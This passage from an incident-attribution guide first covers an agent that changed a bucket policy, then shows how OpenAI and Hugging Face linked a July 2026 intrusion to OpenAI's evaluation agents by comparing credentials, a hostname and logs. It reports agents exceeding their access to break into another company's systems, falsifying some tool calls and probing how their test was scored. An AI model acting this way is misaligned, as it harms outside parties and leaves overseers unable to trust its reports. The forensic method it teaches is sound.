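| Workload | The function "ticket-helper", in the version uploaded on 2 September. |
| Owner | The support engineering team, which maintains the function. Ruth wrote and deployed it. |
| Person responsible | Not decided here. Ruth gave the function access to the bucket. No record shows that she chose or approved this policy. The customer's ticket started the run, but the customer didn't ask for public access. |
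| Records not available | Addresses for Jira edits; reads from the bucket. |
| Evidence that would change the finding | A second use of the same credentials from another workload, or a different clock error at the gateway. |

Deployment records or a team list can usually identify the owner. Responsibility also depends on facts that aren't in the logs, such as whether the company had told engineers to register agents and who had agreed that the role could change bucket policies. A manager should decide who is responsible after hearing from Ruth.

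The analyst should attach the timeline, the file hashes and the results of checking other explanations to the finding, so that someone else can repeat the work. If new evidence changes the finding, she should add a dated correction and keep the original.

### Attributing the Hugging Face intrusion

Ruth's company had the records of both the model calls and the writes. When one company runs the agent and another owns the system it changes, they may have to combine their records. This happened in July 2026, after agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

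| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Period of the attacker's actions, as Hugging Face later reconstructed them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
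| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publish separate reports |

Hugging Face had detailed evidence of the actions from the start. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and attributes them to an autonomous agent framework, but the company could not tell whether the model was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one without restrictions. The agents were actually running inside OpenAI's own tests with some safeguards turned off, so the model was neither.

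*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of Hugging Face's later technical timeline, in which the company says it recovered agent logs from a code sandbox outside its own systems while it was stopping the intrusion. It matched the commands in those logs to records from its own servers and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Combining the two sets of records made the account of the actions much stronger, but it still didn't identify who was running the agents.

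OpenAI, by contrast, knew whose agents were running on its systems but didn't know that they had broken into Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests by accounts linked to Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the agents. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. They also found that the agents had been storing files in someone else's account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its technical report.

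On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this exchange was when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. He dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

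| Evidence | Held by Hugging Face | Held by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A record of those the attacker had taken | Copies in the files that its agents had stored |
| Outside storage account | Appeared in its investigation | Identified as the agents' storage area |
| Artifactory's hostname | Appeared in its investigation | Known to be OpenAI's own server |
| The actions | Recovered agent logs and its own server logs | Transcripts of the agents' runs |
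| Missing until 20 July | Who was running the agents | Confirmation that the agents had broken into Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI's report, the two matching credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. That caution was justified because the agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and had entered the storage account with a credential that was also publicly exposed. If the two matching credentials came from that dataset, a different attacker could have found them and the storage account independently.

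The hostname is harder to explain that way, although an attacker could have planted it or broken into OpenAI as well. By the standards used for Ruth's service, the link was possible based on the credentials alone, and at least probable based on the credentials, shared account and hostname together.

The later reports add to the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. When Hugging Face shut the attackers out on 13 July, some of OpenAI's agents noted that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working, and one told the others. Hugging Face's action therefore showed up in OpenAI's records, which would be very hard to explain if the companies had been investigating different intruders. Together with the credentials, the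 account and the hostname, this is enough to call the attribution to OpenAI's agents established.

OpenAI might eventually have made the link without help, because its transcripts describe the attack. But a transcript is weak evidence of what happened on another company's servers. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contain tool calls the agents deliberately falsified. The examples it found were small tests and easy to spot, but OpenAI still needed Hugging Face's logs to confirm which actions had succeeded.

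The evidence about which models took part is less independent because it comes from OpenAI's records. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and can't rule out a small contribution from other models. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Checking OpenAI's own report was outside the scope of their work.

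METR tested whether its records were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic, but that some of their activity was missing. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls. An analyst with a large case could use both checks. To test completeness, for example, she could take 100 known writes and count how many appear in the agent's log.

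The agents' motive was harder to establish than their identity. Hugging Face inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. METR had the better evidence, though it too relied on software to summarise most of that reasoning.

Both companies revised their accounts as they learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the second model only as a more capable "pre-release model". A week later, it added a dated update saying the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections. Dubach argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve a record of what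 each organisation knew and what changed.

The published evidence identifies the workloads as evaluation agents owned by OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That may be true of the individual actions, but people at OpenAI chose to run the evaluation and set its safeguards. Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the US computer fraud law. The matching credentials can't settle that question, because the answer depends on the law and on what people at the company knew.
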